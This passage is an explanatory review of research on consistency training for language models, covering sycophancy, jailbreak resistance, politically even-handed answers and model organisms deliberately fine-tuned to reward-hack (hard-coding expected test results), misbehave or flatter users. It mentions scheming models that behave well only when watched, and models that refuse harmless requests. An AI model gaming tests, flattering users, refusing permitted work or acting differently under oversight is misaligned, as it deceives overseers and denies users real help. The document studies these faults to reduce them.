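Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 wrapped prompts paired with clean responses. They added the same number of ordinary requests, paired with the model's own answers, to preserve its general ability to follow instructions. They also trained a control model on clean prompts paired with clean responses. The only cue in training was an answer suggested by the user, worded in 64 ways, but they tested the model on nine kinds of cue.

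For most cues, their measure was the *biased reasoning rate*:

B = P(a | x⁺) − P(a | x)

where x is the clean prompt and a is the wrong answer that the cue suggests. The subtraction is necessary because the model sometimes chooses that answer without any cue. The table shows this rate for some of the cues. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

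| Cue | Original model | Control | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A worked example in the prompt has the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options appear in the opposite order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
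| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The improvement on unfamiliar cues is useful because a developer can't list every cue in advance. It depended partly on varying the wording of the user's suggestion. The rate on these cues fell by 37% with varied wordings, but by only 20% with a single wording. Training barely reduced the effect of option order, perhaps because reordering the options adds no text for the model to ignore.

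### Matching internal states

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one it introduces, *activation consistency training*. Activation consistency training trains the model to process the question in the same way whether or not the cue is there, without training it on a response.

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers for that token, known as the *residual stream*. Activation consistency training reduces the squared distance between these numbers for the two prompts:

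L = E[ ‖h_θ(x⁺, t, l) − h₀(x, t, l)‖² ]

Here h_θ is the residual stream in the model being trained, h₀ is the residual stream in a frozen copy of the original model, and E averages over tokens t and layers l. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. When the guess comes first, as in "I think it's 6. What is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36?", the prompts share the entire question. If the guess came last, they might share little more than an end marker, and the method would have much less to match.

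Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean states into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. This is probably close to the maximum, because the model answers only 61% of the questions correctly without a cue. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would avoid any particular one about 87% of the time.

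Training the model to produce those states itself raised the figure to 64%, about 40% of the improvement from copying.

### Results with Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models from Google and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The training questions came from the same three collections that Chua and colleagues used, and each wrapped prompt included a user's preference for a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, asking the questions with a wrong suggestion to measure sycophancy and without one to measure general ability.

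They also tried two other kinds of training. One was fine-tuning on the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. The other was direct preference optimisation, which they used to make the model's response to the clean prompt more likely and its response to the wrapped prompt less likely.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer. The second is its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

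| Model | Original | GPT-3.5 answers | Preference training | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
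| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Both consistency methods reduced sycophancy by about ten points on average, but most of that reduction came from the Gemma models. On Gemini, which started out the least sycophantic, bias-augmented training reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points and accuracy by 1.2. Activation training reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points and accuracy by 2.5, so it was probably not worth doing on that model. Preference training worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

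Irpan and colleagues also tested both methods against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model fulfil harmful requests it would normally refuse. Bias-augmented training blocked far more of them but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

#### Avoiding outdated answers

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model's own answers are better training targets than a fixed collection of answers because the collection can go out of date in two ways. If the developer's guidelines change, the old answers will train the model to follow a policy the developer has abandoned. If the answers came from a weaker model, training on them can make a better model worse.

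The table supports the second point. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 reduced Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, but this is an extreme case because GPT-3.5 was a much older and weaker model. In the jailbreak experiments, the older answers came from models only one generation back. Training on them gave MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than training on fresh answers, but sometimes gave better safety and helpfulness scores.

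The argument about guidelines doesn't depend on these numbers. If a developer changes how a model should respond, new clean answers will follow the new policy as far as the model has learned it. Regenerating them takes little work compared with rewriting a collection by hand. But the developer still has to choose the clean prompts and cues, and check that the clean answers are good enough to copy.

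### Enforcing agreement in other parts of the network

The methods above match either the output or the residual stream. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods that match other parts of the model. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. One method matches how much attention each token gives to earlier ones, and the other matches the states inside the feed-forward step.

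On sycophancy, matching attention and matching feed-forward states both worked better than bias-augmented training on average across five open models. Matching attention cut the biased reasoning rate on held-out questions to 1.9% of its original level, and matching feed-forward states cut it to 19%. These reductions apply to prompts that explicitly suggest an answer. In a separate run, matching attention in Gemma 3 4B cut the biased reasoning rate on MMLU from 51.7% to 0.5%, but the model still gave sycophantic answers 76.6% of the time on a benchmark from Anthropic. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried did much to reduce sycophancy on this benchmark.

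The three methods that match internal states seem to change the model in similar ways, since training with one also reduces the losses of the others. Bias-augmented training changes it differently. Irpan and colleagues had also seen a sign of this difference. During bias-augmented training, the internal states for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart even as the answers became more alike.

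#### Harmless behaviour that disappears

Gautam and colleagues also used consistency training to stop models from taking on the identity of a person described in the prompt. A list of harmless facts about someone's life can lead a model to answer as that person, and its answers may become dangerous if that person is a dictator. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 examples that used facts about Hitler, then tested it on 24 harmful and 20 harmless figures. Training took about 12 minutes per method on one GPU.

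The table shows how often the model took on the identity after reading 32 facts. It also shows a judge's safety rating of the model's answers to two questions about power, where 100 is the safest.

| What training matches | Harmful identities adopted | Harmless identities adopted | Safety with harmful figures | Safety with harmless figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 93% | 97% | 11 | 90 |
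| Output (bias-augmented) | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Residual stream | 39% | 49% | 69 | 96 |
| Feed-forward states | 0% | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Attention | 49% | 52% | 49 | 98 |

Matching feed-forward states lowered the rating for harmless figures from 90 to 60. Gautam and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can no longer engage constructively with facts about a person. But a model that ignored the facts entirely should give similar answers for harmless and harmful figures, and here every harmless figure scored exactly 60 and every harmful one exactly 100. The grading may account for some of the difference.

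Bias-augmented training got perfect safety ratings, but it also stopped the model from answering as Marie Curie or Gandhi. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect. So the model learned to ignore biographies in general, which could be a problem for a teacher who wants it to play Curie in an interview. The tests used questions such as "What is your name?", so they don't show whether the model would still play a part when a user explicitly asked it to.

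Another experiment shows that such a lesson can affect a model's behaviour in other situations. Gemma models start to write responses that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects their work. Bias-augmented training towards calm responses reduced the models' average frustration score, as rated by a judge, from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a request it should refuse.

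### Training on the model's current responses

In bias-augmented training, the model copies responses that it wrote before training started. It never practises recovering from what it would actually write after seeing the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model respond to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of that response:

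δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x⁺, y_<t) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y_<t)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, y_<t is the response up to that point, and p₀ gives the frozen copy's probabilities. Training makes tokens with a high δ less likely.

Suppose the model's prompt includes the guess of 6. For its answer, the model gives "6" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.3, while the frozen copy, whose prompt leaves out the guess, gives them 0.02 and 0.95. Then δ is 3.4 for "6" and −1.2 for "12", so training shifts probability from "6" to "12". Chen and colleagues used frozen copies in a similar way for requests that arrive over several messages.

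Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 prompt pairs based on MMLU and tested them on other questions. The table gives the biased reasoning rate.

| Model | Original | Bias-augmented training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

On-policy training raised how often Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to the clean and wrapped prompts from 84.3% to 89.5%. Bias-augmented training raised it only to 84.6%.

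On-policy training costs more because the model has to write new responses throughout training. Three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total and cost around $50, while six bias-augmented runs took about 2.5 hours and cost $9, including the generation of answers. Neither sum is large for a developer, but both come from training small models.

#### How much ability the models lost

The title's claim of minimal degradation fits the sycophancy training fairly well. On-policy training kept gpt-oss-20b within about 7 points of its original scores on three tests of general ability, while bias-augmented training lowered those scores by 15 to 35 points. The claim is harder to defend for the models that Han and colleagues trained to resist jailbreaks. The next table shows those models' accuracy after training.

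| Model | Test | Original | Bias-augmented training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Advanced science | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Following instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Advanced science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Following instructions | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
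| gpt-oss-20b | Advanced science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Following instructions | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in science and mathematics even with on-policy training. On-policy training usually does better than the alternative in this table, but this loss is not minimal.

The comparison may also be unfair to bias-augmented training. In these runs, its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times that of on-policy training, and it went through only 100 harmful requests five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues made a single pass, tried several learning rates and saw much smaller losses. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b may therefore have more to do with the settings of these runs than with the method.

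### Even treatment of opposing political sides

Sometimes there is no clean prompt to supply a target. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to treat opposing political subjects the same way. A request about gun control and the same request about gun rights should get equally useful answers with equally fair framing. Neither answer can serve as the target for the other, so the researchers used a reward instead.

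For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. It then scored the model's response on a scale from 1 to 5, with the highest reward at the midpoint between the two reference answers. The method multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earns little however balanced it is. The entropy reward in the previous section, by contrast, could favour evasion. On a second set of prompts, the method rewards helpfulness alone.

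Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts of each kind. The test used 1,000 pairs of requests, made by combining 50 pairs of subjects, five request templates and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong). GPT-5.5 scored the responses.

| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
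| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model beat much larger ones, though the larger models had no training on this objective. The last two rows compare training to prompting. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to the prompt made Claude's framing more even but its answers less helpful, whereas training improved both.

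The helpfulness column averages the scores of individual answers, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model treats both sides evenly. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. This matters little at a score of 95.1%, because at most about one pair in ten could combine a full answer with a refusal. On a separate benchmark that compares the two sides, training raised the model's score from 82% to 98%.

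"Balanced" here means halfway between two answers written by Gemini. If one answer is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts toward it. Phan and colleagues raise this problem and checked reference answers from several models before choosing a source, but they haven't tested reference answers written by people. They also note that the subjects come from American and Western politics and that every test used a single message.

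The choice of pairs also matters. One pair is meditation and prayer, and one template asks for evidence that the subject is good. If researchers have found more evidence for one than the other, accurate answers should differ. Training that penalises the difference would encourage false balance, which is on the study's own list of manipulative techniques.

### Remarks that should change the answer

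Every method in this section requires someone to decide what the model should ignore. The decision is easy for a wrong guess at a greatest common divisor. But suppose the user writes, "I think it's 6, because the second number should be 30." This starts with the same words as the guess the model is trained to ignore, but here the user is correcting the question. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, so the answer should change.

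The table shows how three imaginary models would respond to different remarks added to the question about 84 and 36.

| Added remark | Right answer | Model that agrees with the user | Model that ignores all remarks | Model that avoids the user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's 6." | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| "I think it's 12." | 12 | 12 | 12 | Some other number |
| "I think it's 6, because the second number should be 30." | 6 | 6 | 12 | Some other number |

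A test with only wrong guesses covers just the first row, where the last two models look perfect. In the main sycophancy tests by Chua and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues, and Han and colleagues, the suggested answer is always wrong.

The training data also differ in how well they guard against these mistakes. Chua and colleagues used random guesses as suggestions. With four options, a guess matches the target a quarter of the time, so a model gains nothing by avoiding it. Han and colleagues used only wrong suggestions. If a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, the suggestion matches its clean answer in only about 7% of pairs, so training would rarely penalise a model that learned to avoid suggestions. Random guesses still don't solve the problem in the third row, because they never contain useful information.

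Coding agents would often face this problem, as with the programmer's remark that the payment tests are still in use. An argument in the prompt also differs from a bare guess, because the model should check whether the argument is sound. Training a model to ignore arguments would therefore be a mistake, even though many of them are wrong.

Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. They checked accuracy on ordinary questions and willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful, but they say that their tests weren't exhaustive and that attention to detail might have declined more than the results suggest. Neither check includes remarks that should change the answer. The instruction-following test used by Han and colleagues is better suited to detecting this problem, since a model that ignores part of a prompt is likely to miss some instructions. Qwen3-4B's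 large drop on that test could mean that it learned to ignore too much, although it may instead have refused more often.

Han and colleagues also trained models to respond to details that matter. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The age should change the answer, because whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for children that young. The frozen copy received this safety fact but the model in training did not, so it had to learn to recall the fact by itself. After bias-augmented training, the model offered a recipe that allowed whole tomatoes, whereas after on-policy training it explained the danger and declined to recommend such a recipe.

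The researchers also tested the models on harmless requests about similar subjects, to check for needless warnings and refusals. After on-policy training, two of the three models did at least as well as before, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81. This test covers excessive caution, which is a different fault from ignoring what the user says.

A developer could include remarks like the corrected number in the training data, each paired with an answer that takes the remark into account. These examples would serve the same purpose as the contrasting cases that Yan and colleagues used for paraphrases. But the answer to the clean prompt can't be the target for these examples, because the remark should change it. Someone would have to write the target answers, or at least check them, so the method would lose some of the labor savings that make it attractive.

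## Whether consistency training also makes bad behaviour consistent

The cue-based methods train a model on its own answers to clean prompts, which works well if those answers are good. But if the model already has a fault, its answers may contain it. Africa and Mani, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of the faults became less common in most runs, but sycophancy became more common on average.

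### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency far more widely. Ordinary training evaluates each answer by itself, which they think makes many faults difficult or impossible to detect. Suppose a model calls an essay excellent when the user is proud of it and mediocre when the user dislikes it. Either reply might seem reasonable on its own, so we can detect the sycophancy only by comparing the two.

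One proposal is to score related answers together. For two requests x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The model is then trained to maximise the average of φ. Answers to paraphrased requests are consistent if they are equivalent, but for other pairs of requests, consistency can require the answers to differ. For example, a model that says one statement is true should say that a contradicting statement is false.

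Pres and colleagues think this is practical because checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing the right answer. They add that such training only needs to constrain behaviour the model can already produce, not teach new behaviour. But φ, like agreement, doesn't measure whether the behaviour is good. An agent that deletes files for every wording of "tidy up the tests folder" scores as well as one that always reorganises them.

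Pres and colleagues recognise part of this problem. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving uselessly cautious answers, so they recommend adding the consistency score to an ordinary training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

L measures performance against known answers or an outside reward, and λ sets how much consistency counts. With a suitable L, the agent that deletes files would score lower than the one that reorganises them. However, consistency training is attractive largely because it doesn't need correct answers, and none of the seven methods Africa and Mani tested trains on them.

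### Models with a built-in fault

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to show one known fault in order to study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice or flies to learn about humans. Africa and Mani started with seven open models. They fine-tuned each of the five smaller models (7 to 20 billion parameters) five times per fault, with a different random seed each time, and each of the two 70-billion-parameter models once per fault, which produced 108 organisms.

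| Fault | Fine-tuning examples | Test | Average rate of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Programming tasks solved with tricks, such as hard-coding the results that the tests expect | 24 tasks, such as choosing who will grade the model's work | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | Subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
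| Spurious correlation (relying on a misleading pattern) | Restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" only when they are positive | 4,279 reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems in which the model confirms a user's correct greatest common divisor | Similar problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |

The sycophantic models' training data included examples of confirming a user's correct answer, but none of agreeing with a mistake. After training, the models confirmed incorrect answers too.

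For most methods, the organism next answered new prompts (500 in an example with reward hacking), and the method turned its answers into pseudo-labels. Africa and Mani then fine-tuned the organism on the pseudo-labels and measured the fault again.

### What the seven methods vary

| Method | How it works | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The model writes three answers and keeps the one whose tokens it finds most probable | Random sampling |
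| Diverse decoding | The model produces three answers with different ways of choosing tokens, and a separate ranking model picks one | The sampling procedure |
| Self-refinement | The model writes a draft and then an improved version, which becomes the pseudo-label | A second attempt |
| Self-rewarding | The model writes one answer, scores it from 0 to 5 and learns to produce both | Nothing |
| Multi-view consistency | The model answers plainly, step by step and in a structured format, and the plain answer stays if it matches at least one of the others | The requested format |
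| Bias-augmented training | The model learns to respond to a wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one | A cue in the prompt |
| Activation consistency training | The same, but for internal states | A cue in the prompt |

The first five are *answer-labelling* methods because they produce pseudo-labels for ordinary fine-tuning. Self-rewarding is consistency training only in a loose sense, since it doesn't compare one answer with another.

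Only the last three methods change the prompt, and none of them rewords the request. The study therefore doesn't directly show what happens when a developer trains a faulty model on paraphrases, as in Flip-Flop Consistency. The study is still relevant because Flip-Flop Consistency also trains a model on its own answers.

The cue for emergent misalignment was also a strange choice. In the clean prompt, the user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and in the wrapped version they add that they will take significant risks for higher returns. A good financial adviser would consider that, so the two cue-based methods train the model to ignore relevant information.

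### How the faults changed

Across all seven methods, 63% of runs reduced reward hacking and 72% reduced emergent misalignment, but only 25% reduced sycophancy. The paper's main text gives these figures in its passage on answer-labelling methods, but they also include the two cue-based methods. The appendix on statistical tests lists the runs for each method, so we can separate the results for the two groups.

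In this table, the percentage is the share of runs that reduced the fault. The second number is the average change in the fault's rate, in percentage points. The averages for the answer-labelling methods cover only the five smaller models.

| Fault | Five answer-labelling methods | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 53%, −9.1 | 100%, −55.2 | 95%, −48.5 |
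| Emergent misalignment | 64%, −1.8 | 95%, −17.2 | 95%, −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50%, −0.3 | 30%, +9.5 | 70%, −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25%, +4.2 | 10%, +18.8 | 35%, +10.0 |

The answer-labelling methods reduced reward hacking in 72 of 135 runs, which could easily be chance. Their average reduction came mostly from diverse decoding (27.7 points) and self-refinement (11.6). The main text also gives smaller reductions for these two, 21.5 and 9.9 points, apparently because those averages also include the runs with the largest models.

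The rise in sycophancy after bias-augmented training was not statistically significant, since 7 of the 20 runs reduced it. The evidence is stronger for activation training, where only 2 of 20 runs reduced sycophancy, and for self-confidence, where 4 of 27 did. Africa and Mani say that sycophancy got worse in 75% of all sycophancy runs, but that figure also includes runs with no change. They report 602 runs in total, but the results by method add up to 682. This seems to be because the total counts 80 runs for the two cue-based methods together, while the results contain 80 for each.

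The study's earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, fits these results better than the final one, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, because the same procedures reduced some faults and increased another.

#### Damage from the cue-based methods

The two cue-based methods produced the largest changes in the table, but they may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice questions from the previous section, the models averaged 28.2% after activation training and 25.7% after bias-augmented training. Guessing would give 25%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, they scored 5.0% and 1.5%. Scores so far below guessing suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

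A badly damaged model might stop reward hacking because it is no longer able to do it. It might also confirm a wrong divisor because it can't work out the right one. So we can't tell how much of the change came from consistency. Irpan and colleagues used methods with the same names, and accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 2.5 points. The bias-augmented method may have differed, though. The appendix describes matching the model's predictions at positions the two prompts share, whereas Chua and colleagues trained the model on a saved response.

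The ability scores are uncertain. Africa and Mani report an average MMLU score of about 52% for each answer-labelling method, but when they group what seem to be the same runs by starting model, no model averages more than 42%.

### Whether selecting answers explains the changes

Several of these methods draw a number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect on a fault depends on how the score relates to it. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be faulty, selection makes the fault more common, and drawing more answers makes it more common still. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be faulty, selection does the opposite. In symbols, the chance that the selected answer is faulty is

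P(faulty) = E[ η(S_max) ]

where S_max is the highest score among the answers drawn, and η(s) is the chance that an answer with score s is faulty.

Suppose a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Half of the model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. High-scoring answers agree with the user 80% of the time and low-scoring ones 40%, so a single random answer agrees 60% of the time. If the method draws three answers and selects the one with the highest score, it selects a low-scoring answer only when all three have low scores, which has a 1/8 chance. The selected answer therefore agrees with the user 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75% of the time.

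| Answers drawn | High scores go with agreeing | Scores unrelated to agreeing | High scores go with correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The organisms mostly resembled the middle column. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than ten percentage points between groups. For one large model, reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56%. Selecting among such answers can't change the rate much, so it can't explain a fall of 27.7 points.

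The paper also varies the number of answers from 1 to 16 for three methods, testing each for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. Drawing more answers had no steady effect. Self-rewarding reduced hacking by 22.0% with one answer and not at all with eight. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one answer but increased it by 9.8% with two. These percentages seem to be relative to a starting rate of 22.78%, so the largest change would be about five percentage points. That starting rate is hard to reconcile with an example elsewhere in the paper, which gives a rate of about 76% for the same kind of model organism.

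#### Whose answers the model learns from

Africa and Mani think the main cause is what they call *distributional shift*. The pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the organism would normally write, and training moves the model towards them whether or not the method selects among several answers.

In one test of this idea, Africa and Mani replaced half of the pseudo-labels for reward hacking with answers from another model. Answers from a small Llama model without the built-in fault doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Answers from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. So the source of the answers mattered, but a stronger source was not better. The evidence for distributional shift is indirect, and Africa and Mani say a complete causal account is still missing.

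### Controls for sycophancy

*Plain self-training* is a control that separates the effect of consistency from the effect of training a model on its own output. The organism writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on these answers without scoring, comparing or revising them.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
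| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 |

Plain self-training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs, so consistency may have little to do with those improvements. Plain self-training didn't raise sycophancy on average, but four of the five answer-labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring, selecting or refining answers contributes to the rise.

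This conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. Only 30% of plain self-training runs reduced sycophancy, which is close to the figures for several consistency methods. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than plain self-training. Most of the other methods also sampled their answers more randomly, which may have affected the result.

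In another control, an outside reward model, trained to rate the quality of answers, chose among the organism's responses. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was small, at 1.5 points. This result qualifies the advice from Pres and colleagues to combine consistency with an outside reward, because such a reward won't prevent sycophancy if it gives agreeable answers high scores.

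#### Base and instruction-tuned models

The clearest difference was between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A *base model* has learned to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow requests and give responses people prefer. Averaged over the five answer-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani take this as a sign that instruction tuning protects against the problem.

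However, this comparison uses only one pair of models, and the large increase may be particular to Llama-3.1-8B rather than typical of base models. Across all five smaller models, the answer-labelling methods raised sycophancy by about 4 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B's rise of 19.8 points would account for almost all of that average if these figures come from the same runs. In that case, the three models outside the pair rose by only about 0.3 points on average, and two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also seem from their names to be base models.

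We should be cautious about generalising from these results. Sycophancy failed to improve in most runs, but the increase was large mainly in one model. People also mostly use instruction-tuned models, and the one tested hardly changed. Africa and Mani still recommend testing such models after consistency training, because instruction tuning varies between developers and some may apply consistency training before it.

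### When the clean answers are faulty

The results for activation and bias-augmented training seem to contradict the earlier successes with the same methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so training reinforced good answers. The model organisms were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and training reinforced this. Majority training can reinforce a fault in the same way, as the WiC results showed.

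But this explanation doesn't fit the sycophancy experiment very well. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The wrapped prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14. A model that gets the clean question wrong isn't agreeing with the user, because the user hasn't suggested an answer. If the model's clean answers were mostly correct, both methods should have reduced sycophancy. The damage to the models may be a better explanation, or the clean answers may have been worse than the example suggests.

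The quality of the clean answers also can't explain why reward hacking fell. The organisms hacked in 76.1% of cases before consistency training, so most of their own answers should have reinforced the hacking, but both cue-based methods reduced it by about 50 percentage points.

#### Stable and unstable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training affects sycophancy and reward hacking differently because sycophancy is more stable. A sycophantic model can use the same strategy everywhere, praising and confirming what the user says. Reward hacking takes many forms because each task needs its own trick. Training a model to make its answers agree with each other should strengthen a stable pattern and weaken one that changes from answer to answer.

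As evidence, they compared pseudo-labels from a small and a large Llama model on the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This shows that two models hack in different ways, but it doesn't directly show that one model's hacking changes with the prompt or the sampling.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter models were different again. Each fault had only ten runs, from two models and five answer-labelling methods.

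| Fault | Runs that reduced it, smaller models | Runs that reduced it, 70B models | Average change, 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 46% | 90% | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +8.2 |

Reward hacking increased at this size, while spurious correlation, which had hardly changed in the smaller models, fell in nine of ten runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault more stable. That may be true, but stability can then explain either a rise or a fall in the same fault. For stability to be a useful predictor, researchers would have to measure it before training and then check whether the fault rises or falls as expected.

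### Limits and responses

All the faults in this study are artificial. The sycophantic models learned their fault from about 20 examples, and a fault learned so quickly may respond differently to further training from one that developed over a model's whole training. Africa and Mani also didn't test *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims. They expect scheming to be a stable fault, and on their account stable faults are more likely to grow.

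The runs are not fully independent, because the same organisms went through several methods. The 174 sycophancy runs came from at most 27 organisms, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

Language models judged many of the results. Africa and Mani checked one of these judgements by changing the score below which an answer to the open questions counted as misaligned. At every cutoff they tried, at least 96% of 75 runs showed a reduction. This suggests the choice of cutoff doesn't matter much, but the figure at the usual cutoff was 97%, which is hard to reconcile with the 64% in the main results.

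The paper also reports results on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text treats this as more compliance and therefore less safety, but part of the appendix treats a higher score as safer and says that training restored safety. The main text's interpretation matches what the test measures, though a model that had mostly produced useless text could also score higher simply because it had recovered some ability.

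In their discussion of sycophancy, Pres and colleagues give the study one sentence, which says that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in model organisms. They discuss related risks separately. Training could produce a model that is consistent but unsafe, such as one that behaves well whenever it expects someone to check. They don't think these risks are a decisive objection, because a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. That argument concerns a different kind of consistency, between what a model does and what it says about itself, so it doesn't help a user whose coding agent consistently misreads "tidy up".

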